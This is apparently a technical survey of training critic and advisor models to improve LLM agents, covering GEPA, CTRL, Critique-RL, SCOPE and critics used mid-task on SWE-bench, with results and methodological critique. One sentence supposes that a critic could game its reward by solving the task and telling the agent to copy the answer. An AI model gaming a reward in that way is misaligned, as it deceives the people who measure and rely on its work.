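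If the initial prompt's scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten runs is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Given the reported spread, running the unchanged prompt ten times and keeping the best score would yield roughly 20% on Cool and Place, 38% on Pick Two, 46% on Dark, 39% on Read, 33% on PutOn and 19% on Zap. Both reflectors score far above the estimate on Cool and Place. In the ten other comparisons, the untrained reflector exceeds these estimates twice and the trained one seven times, by 1 to 9 points. The untrained reflector may therefore not have improved the prompt on most of these task types.

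The comparison between trained and untrained reflectors is less biased, because both get ten chances, but it can still favour the reflector whose prompts vary more in quality.

Choosing the best of ten prompts also weakens the evidence that the reflector keeps improving its prompts beyond the four turns used in training, because the best score so far cannot fall as turns are added. If all ten prompts were equally good, about 60% of the winners would come after the fourth turn. The actual shares were 45 to 55% on ALFWorld and 33 to 38% on MiniHack, which show no sign of steady improvement.

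### From dungeons to households

Shalev and colleagues also tested the MiniHack reflectors on all six ALFWorld task types. The reflector trained with batches of five beat the untrained reflector on four types, most clearly on heating objects (40.6% against 21.9%), and did worse on the other two. It led by 5.8 points on average. The reflector trained with batches of three did worse than the untrained reflector on all six types, by 8.5 points on average. On cleaning objects, it scored 39.6% against 56.7%.

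The gain from the successful transfer is smaller when measured against the best untrained alternative. The MiniHack reflector trained with batches of five averaged 54.0% over the six types, compared with 52.3% for an untrained reflector that read batches of three.

### Improving a prompt without training a reflector

An untrained model can also write lessons that carry over to new tasks if a search tests them and discards the bad ones. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes such a search. GEPA keeps a pool of prompts. In each round, it picks one and runs the agent with it on a few training tasks. An ordinary language model then reads the trajectories, the scores and any text from the grader, such as compiler errors, and rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt does better on those tasks, it joins the pool and GEPA scores it on a validation set. GEPA finally returns the prompt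 with the best average validation score, and Agrawal and colleagues test it on separate tasks.

An optimizer that always revises the best prompt tends to get stuck on one strategy. GEPA instead picks a prompt to revise from those that have the top score on at least one validation task, and is more likely to pick those that lead on many. On four benchmarks, this gained 12.4 points over the starting prompt, compared with 6.1 for always revising the best prompt.

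One of GEPA's prompts for HotpotQA contains a lesson that applies to new questions. The agent searches once, reads a summary of what it found, and has to write a second search query. The prompt tells the agent to search for the missing information rather than rephrase the question. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish and the question asks about the wider region, the agent should search for the region.

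With Qwen3-8B as the agent, GEPA's prompts raised the average score on six benchmarks from 45.2 to 54.9. Training the agent's weights with GRPO raised it to 48.9, using 24,000 attempts per benchmark compared with about 3,900 on average for GEPA. GRPO did better on competition mathematics (38.0 against 32.0). The prompts GEPA wrote for Qwen3-8B also raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts written for GPT-4.1 mini.

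GEPA can still learn overly specific lessons when it has few tasks to learn from. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) used it on 12 hard command-line tasks with GPT-5.5 as the agent. The success rate on those tasks rose from 62.5% to 70.8%, while the prompt grew from 5 lines to 103, and the new text was organised as lessons named after individual tasks. When ten new tasks were added to the set, the agent scored 54.5% overall, compared with 56.8% using the original prompt. That works out at 7 successes in 20 attempts at the new tasks, compared with 10 using the original prompt. The difference is small, and Wang and colleagues work for a company that makes one of the rival methods they tested.

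### A trained prompt writer against GEPA

*RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) trains a reflector to do what GEPA does, but in one step. Qwen3.5-9B reads ten of the agent's attempts and writes a single prompt for all later tasks. The reflector's reward is the agent's accuracy when it answers the same ten questions with the new prompt, much as in In-context Training. The evaluation is more careful, because each score is the average of ten prompts on a separate test set, without selecting the best one.

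Singhal and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b as the agent. They trained one reflector on each of the first three benchmarks in the table and none on JustLogic, which tests deduction. Enigmata is a set of puzzles, and PlanBench tasks involve planning how to stack blocks.

| Writer of the prompt | Enigmata | BBEH | PlanBench | JustLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline prompt) | 34.8% | 15.3% | 5.2% | 48.4% |
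| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 40.3% | 19.7% | 22.3% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained | 51.6% | 27.5% | 46.6% | 53.0–54.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, untrained for this | 44.8% | 23.0% | 43.5% | 59.6% |
| Claude Opus 5, untrained for this | 41.4% | 22.2% | 58.1% | 55.4% |

Training more than doubled the reflectors' gain over the baseline prompt on the three benchmarks used for training. The trained reflectors also beat GEPA on Enigmata and BBEH, but GEPA did better on PlanBench, with 50.8%. Each reflector could have memorised a good prompt for its own benchmark. Shalev and colleagues avoided this shortcut by testing on new types of task. On JustLogic, where memorising could not help, training added only 3 to 4 points, and GEPA scored much higher, at 65.5%. GEPA had the advantage of testing its candidate prompts on JustLogic questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol writing the revisions.

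The reflector may have partly learned to make the agent work harder. One of its prompts contains instructions not to guess, to write out every step and to check the result. The agent ran at low reasoning effort, on benchmarks that Singhal and colleagues had chosen because more reasoning helps. Among other agents tested on Enigmata, the larger gpt-oss-120b gained 12.3 points and GPT-5 nano gained 1.2, while three other models lost 1.7 to 3.4 points.

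Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Evolve*, report a more favourable result for training. They rewarded a 4-billion-parameter model when its edits to its own instructions improved later performance. The trained model beat both GEPA and untrained editors based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on database queries and general-knowledge questions.

### Lessons kept in the reflector's weights

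A reflector can also store lessons from many tasks in its own weights and give each new task only the advice that fits it. SAMULE, by Ge and colleagues, does this with supervised fine-tuning. An untrained model first compares each failed attempt with a reference solution. It then compares several attempts at the same task and sorts their mistakes into types. Finally, it gathers failures of the same type from different tasks and writes a general lesson about them. A smaller model is trained on summaries of these three analyses and learns to write such advice from the failed attempt alone.

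| Benchmark | Reflexion | Fixed list of cross-task lessons | SAMULE |
|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | 5.6% | 9.4% | 20.0% |
| Natural Plan, trips | 50.0% | 51.6% | 60.3% |
| Natural Plan, meetings | 40.5% | 42.0% | 48.5% |

The general lessons helped only a little when the agent received them as a fixed list, which included lessons unrelated to its mistake. The trained reflector gained another 6 to 11 points by fitting its advice to the failed plan. It also beat the DPO version of Retroformer on all three benchmarks. The agent in these tests retries a task it has just failed, so the results show that experience with other tasks can improve advice about a retry, but not that it helps on a first attempt.

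Asawa and colleagues test first attempts more directly. In one experiment, an advisor model guides an agent that writes reviews for five named users, each with a preferred length that the task does not mention. Before training, the advisor recommended 500 to 600 words for a user who wanted ten. After training on other reviews for the same users, it recommended 8 to 10. The average reward reached 0.94 out of 1, while GEPA barely improved on the agent alone. With 100 users, even a prompt that listed everyone's preference scored only 0.63, compared with 0.85 for the advisor. So a fixed prompt can contain the right lesson and still fail, because the agent has to find and apply it.

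A reflector can also learn lessons about how to work. Asawa and colleagues trained an advisor on issues from one software library to help Gemini 2.5 Flash fix other issues in fewer steps. Without advice, Gemini averaged 19.1 steps and fixed 61.2% of the issues. Advice from an untrained advisor cut the average to 13.7 steps but lowered the share fixed to 52.6%. With the trained advisor, Gemini averaged 14.4 steps and still fixed 61.2%. The advisor learned, for example, to recommend searching the files for a relevant term instead of listing folders.

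Training an advisor for GPT-4o mini brought no significant gain on MATH-500. Asawa and colleagues attribute this to the agent having already learned what the advisor could teach it, as they do for GPT-5 on Kalamang.

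## Can a critic trained on test results help when no tests can be run?

Agents sometimes have to write code that nobody can test yet. The tests may not exist, the program may need software that is hard to install, or a run may take too long. A run on MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning tasks, can last nine hours, according to *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (Maimon, Yoran and colleagues, 2026). A critic that learned from test results during training might still help in these cases.

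The main evidence comes from Xie and colleagues' method, CTRL (Critic Training via Reinforcement Learning). Without running any tests, their critic raised an agent's score on competition problems from 7.88% to 11.76%, as much as an untrained critic that saw the test results. Its gains on other benchmarks were smaller, and in one comparison it did worse than the untrained critic.

### Training with the test results, then without them

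The agent and the critic both start as Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion parameters, and the agent stays frozen. The critic reads the problem and the agent's program, then writes an analysis, suggestions for improvement and a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". Its prompt forbids it from giving the solution directly. The agent revises the program in response, and the loop repeats until the verdict is "correct".

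In the first stage of training, the critic learns by imitating good critiques, but an untrained model writes few of them. Xie and colleagues therefore give the model a hint based on the test results. If the program passes every test, the hint is to give brief praise, and if it fails every test, the hint is to start again. If it passes only some tests, the hint contains a failing input with the expected and actual outputs, and if it crashes, the hint contains the error. Xie and colleagues then delete the hint and fine-tune the critic to write the same critique from the problem and the program alone.

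The faulty `check` function subtracts 1 from n instead of from twice the reverse. The hint would show that `check(73)` returned False when the test expected True, making the mistake easier to find. After training, the critic has to find the mistake just by reading the function.

With a critic that was only fine-tuned, the score was 8.36%, the same as with an untrained critic. This is probably because the example critiques sound confident, since their writer had seen the test results, and the critic learned to sound just as confident without seeing any.

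The second stage uses GRPO. The critic writes eight critiques of the same program, and the agent revises the program once in response to each. A revised program yᵢ earns a reward R(yᵢ) of 1 if it passes all the tests and 0 if it doesn't. The advantage of critique i is

Aᵢ = (R(yᵢ) − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. Training makes critiques with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If two of the eight revisions pass, μ is 0.25 and σ is 0.43, so the two successful critiques get +1.73 and the other six get −0.58. If only one passes, its critique gets +2.65. Training uses four first programs for each of 18,820 problems, so two passes through the data take about 1.2 million revisions.

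Xie and colleagues first tried PPO, but it was unstable. The reward depends on two random steps, the critic's choice of words and the agent's response to them, so even a good critique sometimes earns 0. PPO also uses a second network to predict the reward, which is hard because the reward depends on the whole critique, and one that starts with a correct diagnosis can still end in a harmful suggestion. The network's predictions fluctuated, so they were a poor guide for training.

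GRPO doesn't need the value predictions that PPO uses, but the agent's response still adds noise because each critique gets only one revision. The evidence against PPO is a curve showing unstable value predictions. It doesn't compare finished critics, and Retroformer's reflector did improve with PPO.

### Repairs and breakages on competition problems

The next table shows the results on CodeContests after one revision. The last two columns show repairs as a share of the 92.12% of first programs that were wrong, and breakages as a share of the 7.88% that were right.

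| Critic | Score | Repairs, share of all problems | Breakages, share of all problems | Repair rate | Breakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88% | – | – | – | – |
| Untrained | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% | 2.5% | 23% |
| Untrained, with test results | 11.76% | 3.88% | 0% | 4.2% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 10.67% | 4.85% | 2.06% | 5.3% | 26% |
| CTRL, fine-tuning only | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% | 3.8% | 38% |
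| CTRL, both stages | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% | 5.1% | 11% |

CTRL broke one in nine of the programs that were already correct, though these were a very small share of all problems. The untrained critic broke correct programs at more than twice that rate. Of the 3.4 points that training added, 2.4 came from repairing more programs and 1.0 from breaking fewer.

The trained critic and the untrained critic with test results reached the same score, but training produced more repairs, while the test results prevented all breakages. When the agent received the test results directly, without a critique to interpret them, its score rose much less, to only 8.97%.

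These rates rest on few programs. The percentages are consistent with five runs of 165 problems, in which 65 programs were correct before revision and 760 were wrong. By that count, revision with the untrained critic broke 15 correct programs, and revision with the trained critic broke 7. The evidence on repairs is somewhat stronger, with 19 wrong programs repaired using the untrained critic and 39 using the trained one, though the five runs repeat the same problems.

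Fresh attempts at only the programs the critic rejected might also raise the score. Xie and colleagues do not report a comparison with this approach, which matters because the agent often made large changes in response to CTRL's critiques. The revised programs had an average similarity to the originals of 0.31, compared with 0.48 for self-critique, on a scale where 1 means identical code.

The critic's verdicts were only moderately reliable. Xie and colleagues report F1 scores of 93.2 for passing programs and 45.0 for failing ones, but these labels are probably reversed, because the scores are impossible together if the critic judged the agent's first programs, 92% of which fail. If so, the critic is good at recognising failing programs but poor at recognising passing ones.

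Fine-tuning produced most of the improvement in the critic's verdicts, raising the average of the two F1 scores from 61.2 to 68.6. Reinforcement learning raised the average only to 69.1 but cut the breakage rate from 38% to 11%. The critic may therefore have learned to give advice that does less damage when its verdict is wrong.

### Why five rounds gain less than one round predicts

Xie and colleagues trained the critic on single revisions, but it still helped when they repeated the loop. The table compares the scores with what they would be if the rates from the first round stayed constant.

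| Rounds | Score with CTRL | Prediction from constant rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.76% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 14.18% | 15.0% |
| 3 | 15.15% | 17.8% |
| 5 | 16.24% | 22.0% |

If the rates of repair and breakage had stayed constant, five rounds would have repaired 19% of the programs that were wrong at first and broken 39% of those that were right. In fact, they repaired 10% and broke 11%. Both rates fell, but the drop in repairs mattered more because there were many more wrong programs than right ones.

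The stopping rule helps explain both changes. Once the critic accepts a program, the agent stops revising it. This protects correct programs from later damage, but leaves wrong programs unfixed if the critic accepts them. Repairs also become rarer because the first round fixes the easier failures.

Five rounds with the untrained critic raised the score to only 9.21%, and five with GPT-4o as the critic raised it to 12.48%. CTRL's advantage over the untrained critic grew from 3.4 points after one round to 7.0 after five. Xie and colleagues describe CTRL's total gain as a relative improvement of 106.1%, which is large partly because the agent's initial score was so low. The absolute gain is 8.4 points, and it takes up to eleven model calls per problem instead of one.

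### Smaller gains elsewhere, and slower programs

Xie and colleagues also tested the critic on LiveCodeBench, which collects recent competition problems that models are less likely to have seen in training, and on MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests. They paired the critic with both GPT-4o and the agent from training. The untrained critic in the table is the same Qwen model before training.

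| Agent and benchmark | No critic | Untrained, 1 round | CTRL, 1 round | Untrained, 5 rounds | CTRL, 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, LiveCodeBench | 30.54% | 32.14% | 33.21% | 29.64% | 33.39% |
| Qwen, MBPP+ | 77.83% | 77.83% | 78.84% | 76.03% | 78.68% |
| GPT-4o, CodeContests | 20.61% | 20.24% | 23.03% | 19.52% | 25.45% |
| GPT-4o, LiveCodeBench | 32.32% | 35.36% | 33.39% | 35.54% | 34.11% |
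| GPT-4o, MBPP+ | 77.67% | 76.67% | 77.83% | 76.08% | 77.94% |

Training helped in four of these five pairings, but three of the four gains were only about a point after one round. With GPT-4o on LiveCodeBench, the untrained critic did better by 2.0 points. It fixed nearly twice as many wrong solutions as CTRL (3.93% of all problems against 2.14%) and broke slightly fewer correct ones. The percentages fit a set of 112 problems, so the difference is about two problems per run and could be chance. The one-point gains could also be chance.

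On MBPP+, where the agent's first answer is usually right, training the critic mainly kept it from making answers worse. Five rounds of critique from GPT-4o lowered Qwen's score from 77.83% to 74.60%, while five rounds from the CTRL critic raised it slightly.

CTRL also made programs slower. On LiveCodeBench, 16.61% of the programs revised with CTRL's advice ran out of time, compared with 10.54% of the original programs and 8.93% of those revised with GPT-4o's advice. Xie and colleagues attribute this to more comprehensive solutions.

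One of their sample critiques suggests another reason. The problem is to count the substrings of a string of 0s and 1s that contain at most k zeros or at most k ones. The agent's program counts each group efficiently and adds the totals, so it double-counts substrings that belong to both groups. Subtracting the overlap would fix this. The critic mentions the overlap but recommends checking every possible substring with nested loops, which would give the right answer but take far longer on long strings. The training reward depended only on whether the revised program passed, so it did not favor a fast correct program over a slower one that still finished in time.

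### Learning to predict the test results

CTRL's reward teaches the critic to judge programs only indirectly, through what the agent does next. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of reward on mathematics and found that it left the critic's judgement weak. When the reward was the correctness of the revised answer, the critic became too cautious. It led the agent to change fewer right answers to wrong ones, but barely got better at helping the agent correct wrong answers. When the reward favoured corrections over keeping right answers, the critic helped the agent correct more wrong answers but also encouraged it to change right ones.

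Their remedy is to train the critic's judgement first, giving it a reward of 1 when its verdict matches the reference answer. The second stage adds a reward for the revised answer and keeps the one for correct verdicts. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH, a set of competition problems, with no oracle at test time.

| Critic's training | Agent's final score | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
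| No critic | 45.7% | – |
| Imitation only | 51.8% | 67.6% |
| CTRL | 53.9% | 71.4% |
| Critique-RL | 58.4% | 85.2% |

Rewarding the verdict directly improved both the verdicts and the final answers. The critic also did better than CTRL when an oracle supplied the verdict, which suggests that learning to recognise errors improved its advice as well.

For code, a model can predict a program's output instead of running it. Maimon and colleagues trained models on step-by-step descriptions of real program runs, then rewarded them for predicting outputs correctly. In their repair loop, the model writes a program, predicts its output on the example tests in the problem statement, compares the predictions with the expected outputs, and then submits or rewrites the program. The loop needs tests with known answers, but it doesn't need to run them. The same model writes, predicts and repairs, so there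 is no separate reflector.

Meta's coding model CWM was trained to revise its programs using test results, then tested on 282 CodeContests problems. It scored 63.2% with predicted results, about 2 points below the 65.3% it scored with real ones. With predicted results, revision fixed 25% of the wrong programs and broke 9% of the right ones, which raised the score from 57.8% to 63.2%. A version of CWM trained only to solve problems scored 60.8% without revision, so the net gain over ordinary training was 2.4 points.

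Without the extra training, the same loop lowered the original CWM's score from 49.0% to 44.2% and Qwen3-32B's from 44.7% to 34.1%. Maimon and colleagues found that the untrained models often predicted the output wrongly and ignored the feedback. They also found that choosing among ten independent programs by their predicted results worked better than repairing one program in up to ten turns, although the repair loop used only 3.3 turns on average.

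A model trained to predict outcomes can also work as a separate judge. CWM, trained only to predict outputs, correctly predicted 86.1% of the outputs of Qwen3-32B's programs. *SWE-Critix* (2026) extends the approach to whole trajectories of coding agents, giving the critic a reward of +1 when its verdict matches the unit tests and −1 when it does not. In *ExecuCritic*, Cao and He (2026) train a critic alongside the coder to predict passes and failures. *Aletheia* (2026) reports that existing predictors of this kind are brittle, since rewriting a program without changing what it does can mislead them.

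### A critic that began as a theorem prover

*SCOPE* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B as its critic, a model trained to write proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. Such models break a theorem into smaller subgoals, and Zhang and colleagues expect this to help with programs too. The critic lists what the program must do, explains where the draft falls short, and adds a checklist of unusual cases. It writes all of this in ordinary text and doesn't prove any of it.

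In one example, the task is to count how many different three-digit even numbers can be made from a set of digits. For 0, 2 and 2, the answer is two (202 and 220), but the agent's program also counts 022. The critic identifies the missing condition, that the first digit can't be zero, and the agent needs to change only that part of the program.

The critic first imitates 528 critiques that DeepSeek-V3 wrote. GRPO then trains it on a weighted sum of two rewards,

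R = w₁ × R_dense + w₂ × R_sparse

The dense reward scores the text of the critique. It combines similarity to DeepSeek-V3's critique with a quality rating from GPT-5.2, so every critique gets some signal even if no revision works. The sparse reward is the test score of the revised program minus that of the draft, with partial credit for passing some tests. Subtracting the draft's score doesn't change which of two critiques of the same draft scores higher, as with Retroformer's reward.

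The next table shows results on 175 problems from version 6 of LiveCodeBench. Qwen3-Coder-30B writes the programs in every row, and Qwen3-8B is the critic for Self-Refine and Reflexion.

| Method | Critic sees test results | Problems solved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder alone | – | 36 | 20.6% |
| Self-Refine | No | 58 | 33.1% |
| Reflexion | Yes | 64 | 36.6% |
| SCOPE, untrained | No | 64 | 36.6% |
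| SCOPE, imitation only | No | 62 | 35.4% |
| SCOPE, fully trained | No | 69 | 39.4% |

SCOPE's critic sees only the problem and the draft, so SCOPE beat Reflexion without the test results that Reflexion used. Zhang and colleagues describe the revision as iterative but do not specify how many rounds it runs or what ends it. They do not mention using tests in the loop, and their results on a second benchmark, BigCodeBench-Hard, suggest that they did not. SCOPE failed 7 tasks there that the coder alone had solved, which would be unlikely if the loop had stopped as soon as a draft passed the scoring tests.

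An untrained critic accounts for 28 of the 33 additional problems SCOPE solves on LiveCodeBench, and training accounts for the other five. Even if the trained and untrained critics differed on only those five problems, the trained critic would do better on all five by chance one time in 32 if the two were equally good.

The starting model might explain why untrained SCOPE solved six more problems than Self-Refine, since neither critic saw test results. But the critics also used different instructions, and SCOPE may have had more rounds. Zhang and colleagues didn't give Qwen3-8B the same training or structured format, so they didn't test whether starting from a theorem prover helps.

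The coder's own score also looks too low. *Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny et al., 2026) reports a score of 36.6% for Qwen3-Coder-30B, averaged over ten runs, on Python problems from the same version of LiveCodeBench. *Multi-LCB* converted some problems to a different input format, so the scores are not exactly comparable, but the 16-point difference is as large as Reflexion's entire gain. In SCOPE's experiments, the coder alone solved only 26 of 43 easy problems, while every method with feedback solved at least 39. Some of the first programs may have failed for simple reasons, such as formatting, that almost any second attempt would fix. Measured against the *Multi-LCB* score, SCOPE's advantage would be about 3 points.

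On BigCodeBench-Hard, a set of 148 Python tasks unlike those in training, the coder alone solved 51, Reflexion 54 and SCOPE 63. SCOPE repaired 20% of the coder's failures and broke 14% of its successes. Reflexion repaired almost as many failures but must have broken 13 of the coder's successes, which is a lot for a method that sees test results. The critic trained by imitation alone solved 62 tasks, so reinforcement learning added just one. The untrained critic has no score on this benchmark, so the total effect of training is unknown.

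### Can a weaker critic guide a stronger agent?

If a small critic can improve a large agent, training the critic could be much cheaper than training the agent. Before training CTRL, Xie and colleagues tried untrained Qwen critics and agents of three sizes on CodeContests and gave the critics test results. The table shows the relative change in the agent's score.

| Agent | 7B critic | 14B critic | 32B critic |
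|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | −33% | +22% | −11% |
| 14B | −9% | −9% | +9% |
| 32B | 0% | +30% | +50% |

Xie and colleagues conclude that a critic less capable than the agent usually lowers the score. Their table doesn't support this, because only one of the three pairs with a smaller critic did worse, and the 14B critic raised the 32B agent's score by 30%. The percentages also fit starting scores of only 9 to 11 solved problems, so a 9% change could be a single problem. Based on these results, they trained only a 32B critic, so we don't know whether their training would work for a smaller one.

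The experiments with GPT-4o properly test a weaker critic only on CodeContests, where GPT-4o alone scored 20.61% and the Qwen agent 7.88%, because the two models were almost equally good on LiveCodeBench and MBPP+. On CodeContests with GPT-4o as the agent, training the critic raised its repair rate from 4.4% to 6.3% and cut its breakage rate from 19% to 12%. So a critic can help an agent that is much better at the task, although this critic did harm before training.

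Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, report larger gains with a much smaller critic. Their method, Caddie, trains a 4-billion-parameter critic to advise a frozen agent of the same size while the agent works, and rewards the critic for the agent's eventual success. They then pair the critic with larger agents, which can ask for advice up to three times per task. The next table gives results on MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several passages.

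| Agent | No critic | Untrained 4B critic | Trained 4B critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 21.6% | 23.3% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28.4% | 34.8% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46.6% | 45.3% | 55.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 38.6% | 34.4% | 51.0% |

The untrained critic lowered the scores of the two strongest agents, while the trained critic raised them by 9 and 12 points. Using a stronger critic without training it did not help either. Kimi K3's score fell to 30.2% when an untrained Kimi K3 criticised its work. The trained critic helped less when the agent had to search Wikipedia instead of choosing among 20 supplied passages, raising Kimi K3's score by 6 points and Qwen3.8-27B's by less than 1.

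A critic that is weaker in general may not be weaker on the task it was trained for. Polezhaev and colleagues also trained a 4B agent directly on MuSiQue, and it scored 49.7% without a critic, more than any of the larger agents in the table. The small critic may likewise have become better than those agents at these questions. The same may be true of the tax advisor that Asawa and colleagues used with GPT-5.2. In an extreme case that Polezhaev and colleagues recognise, a critic on a single-step task could earn its reward by solving the problem and telling the agent to copy the answer.

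Tasks unlike those in training are a better test of general skill at criticism. With Qwen3.8-27B as the agent, the critic trained on the Wikipedia version of MuSiQue raised the success rate on simulated customer service tasks from 50.3% to 58.1% for retail and from 74.4% to 78.1% for airlines. The retail set has only 40 tasks and the airline set only 20. An untrained Kimi K3 critic did slightly better on retail (59.7%) but lowered the airline score to 62.5%. The critic trained with supplied passages helped on both customer service sets, but it lowered Qwen3.8-27B's score on DeepDive, which requires searching the web, from 48.8% to 44.5%.

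A weak critic can also be used to train a stronger agent instead of advising it. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weaker model criticises the stronger model's answers. A frozen copy of the stronger model is given these critiques and serves as a teacher, which the stronger model learns to match without seeing the critiques itself. The critic never has to supply a correct answer or a final verdict, and it is no longer needed after training.

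## Do trained critics help coding agents in the middle of long tasks?

Fixing a GitHub issue can take an agent dozens of commands, and one early mistake can waste all the later ones. A critic like CTRL's, which reads a finished program, comes too late to prevent that. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) instead trained small critics to advise agents every few steps. On SWE-bench Verified, the critics raised the scores of six agents by 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points, and most of the gain came from training the critics. But the agents were weak, and none solved more than 22% of the issues alone. Tests of mid-task advice on stronger agents mostly show smaller gains, and one shows a large loss.

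### Advice before the outcome is known

*Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line agents, found that they typically keep working after an error that makes success impossible. Advice before that error could save the attempt, and advice to stop afterward could at least avoid wasted steps.

Mid-task advice avoids two problems of retry loops. The agent still makes one attempt and submits once, so the score is an ordinary pass@1, and no oracle decides which attempts get help. But attempts that would have succeeded anyway also get advice, and it can make them fail. The critic has to judge unfinished work, in which a command that looks pointless may be a sensible way to explore the code.

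Long tasks also make it harder to reward the critic for results. An agent that has 150 steps and gets advice every five can receive nearly 30 critiques, and the final test result does not show which of them mattered. Polezhaev and colleagues address this by pausing the agent at one point, having the critic write 16 critiques, and letting the agent continue to the end of the task once with each. On ALFWorld, their 4-billion-parameter agent solved 23.8% of tasks alone, 20.2% with an untrained critic and 49.7% with a trained one. But the method has to restore the environment to the same state and run the rest of the task 16 times, which takes a lot of compute when each run is a long coding session.

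### Learning from a stronger critic

Gandhi and colleagues avoid this problem because they don't reward the critic based on whether the agent goes on to fix the issue, whereas CTRL's reward depended on that. Their critic still reads environment feedback, since the trajectory contains the output of every command, including any tests the agent runs.

In the first stage, agents worked on 500 training issues, and every five steps the teacher model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the trajectory so far and wrote a critique. Opus checked for 12 kinds of error, such as repeating a step, misunderstanding the problem or failing to verify the work, then judged whether the agent was on track and gave one or two sentences of guidance. The prompt forbade commands, code changes and hints about where in the code to look. Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters learned to reproduce these critiques through supervised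 fine-tuning. Gandhi and colleagues included critiques from failed attempts in the training data because they reasoned that success depends more on the agent than on the critic.

After this stage, the student was better at spotting errors than at advising on them. Its error labels agreed fairly well with the teacher's (an F1 score of 0.74). But another model, acting as judge, rated only 29% of the student's guidance both correct and specific, compared with 67% of the teacher's. Another 53% of the student's guidance pointed in the right direction but was too vague, and 18% recommended the wrong steps.

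The second stage used DPO to train the 4B critic to give better guidance. The critic wrote ten critiques at each point, and Opus chose the best and the worst. Gandhi and colleagues kept the pair only if the best critique was both correct and clear and the worst was not. Opus judged the critiques without seeing how the agent would respond to them.

### Results for six agents

The table shows the percentage of the 500 SWE-bench Verified issues that each agent solved. The same critics advised all six agents, whose weights were frozen.

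| Agent | No critic | Untrained 4B | 4B, fine-tuned | 4B, with DPO | 8B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8 | 10.2 | 11.4 | 14.4 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0 | 20.2 | 24.2 | 26.2 | 25.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0 | 6.8 | 9.8 | 14.8 | 13.0 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6 | 29.8 | 35.2 | 35.8 | 37.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4 | 16.8 | 31.2 | 34.8 | 31.4 |
| o3-mini | 19.0 | 20.4 | 27.6 | 28.2 | 29.4 |

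The untrained 4B critic raised scores by 1.9 points on average, and the same critic raised them by 10.2 after both stages of training, so training accounts for 8.3 points of the gain. The difference between the trained and untrained critics was largest for GPT-OSS-120B, whose scores the untrained critic lowered. In Retroformer and Re-ReST, by contrast, most of the gain came from the parts of the method that needed no trained reflector.

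Each score is the better of two runs, one with advice every 5 steps and one with advice every 10. If the two intervals were equally good, picking the higher score would add only about a point on average, and the untrained critic benefits from the same choice. The paper lists the same top scores for the 5-step interval in its significance tests, so using that interval throughout would apparently have given the same range of gains.

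The paper does not report the numbers of repairs and breakages, but its significance tests depend only on those two numbers, so both can be worked out for the best critic with each agent.

| Agent | Issues repaired | Issues broken | Repair rate | Breakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 40 | 12 | 9% | 27% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 45 | 14 | 11% | 14% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67 | 8 | 14% | 53% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 97 | 17 | 25% | 16% |
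| GPT-OSS-120B | 87 | 15 | 22% | 15% |
| o3-mini | 66 | 14 | 16% | 15% |

Some of these changes would probably happen in any second run, since small early differences can change the rest of an attempt. Gandhi and colleagues reduced this noise by giving each run with the critic the same first steps as the run without it. Repairs outnumber breakages by too much for chance to explain any of the six gains. But the breakage rates are not low, and they matter little here only because the agents had few successes to lose.

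### What the advice changed

Part of the gain over working alone came from getting agents to submit a fix at all. GLM-4.7-Flash submitted one in only 36% of its runs without a critic, and in 83% with the 8B critic. After step 100, the critic gets an added instruction to recommend submitting before the limit. The agent working alone got no such reminder, and Gandhi and colleagues do not test a simple automatic one.

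That reminder cannot explain the effect of training, because the untrained critic received the same instruction. With GPT-OSS-20B, the untrained critic already raised the share of runs that ended in a submission from 58% to 99%. Training made the critic better at directing agents to the right files. The share of fixes that changed at least one of those files rose from 37% with the untrained critic to 55% with the trained one for GPT-OSS-20B, and from 47% to 76% for GPT-OSS-120B.

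For example, on a Django issue, the agent was using a text-editing command to insert a method into a file, but the command's search pattern matched in several places, so each run added more duplicates. At step 10, the trained critic pointed out the repetition and the unsuitable tool, and recommended rewriting the file with a script. The agent submitted a correct fix ten steps later.

The untrained 8B critic gave much less varied advice. Of the 354 errors it reported, 330 were failures to verify the work, and its usual remedy was to run a test script. On another Django issue, it recommended a test that the agent had not set up, and the agent then submitted a corrupted file. Fine-tuning raised the share of critiques that followed the required format from 43% to 86%, and cut the share that contained invented commands from 19% to zero. Training therefore partly taught the critic to follow its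 instructions, which a larger model might do without training.

The comparison with Opus supports this. Opus, used as an untrained critic under the same rules, raised Qwen3-32B's score from 8.8% to 26.8% and Qwen3-Next-80B's from 20.0% to 38.2%. The best trained critic's gains were about a third as large.

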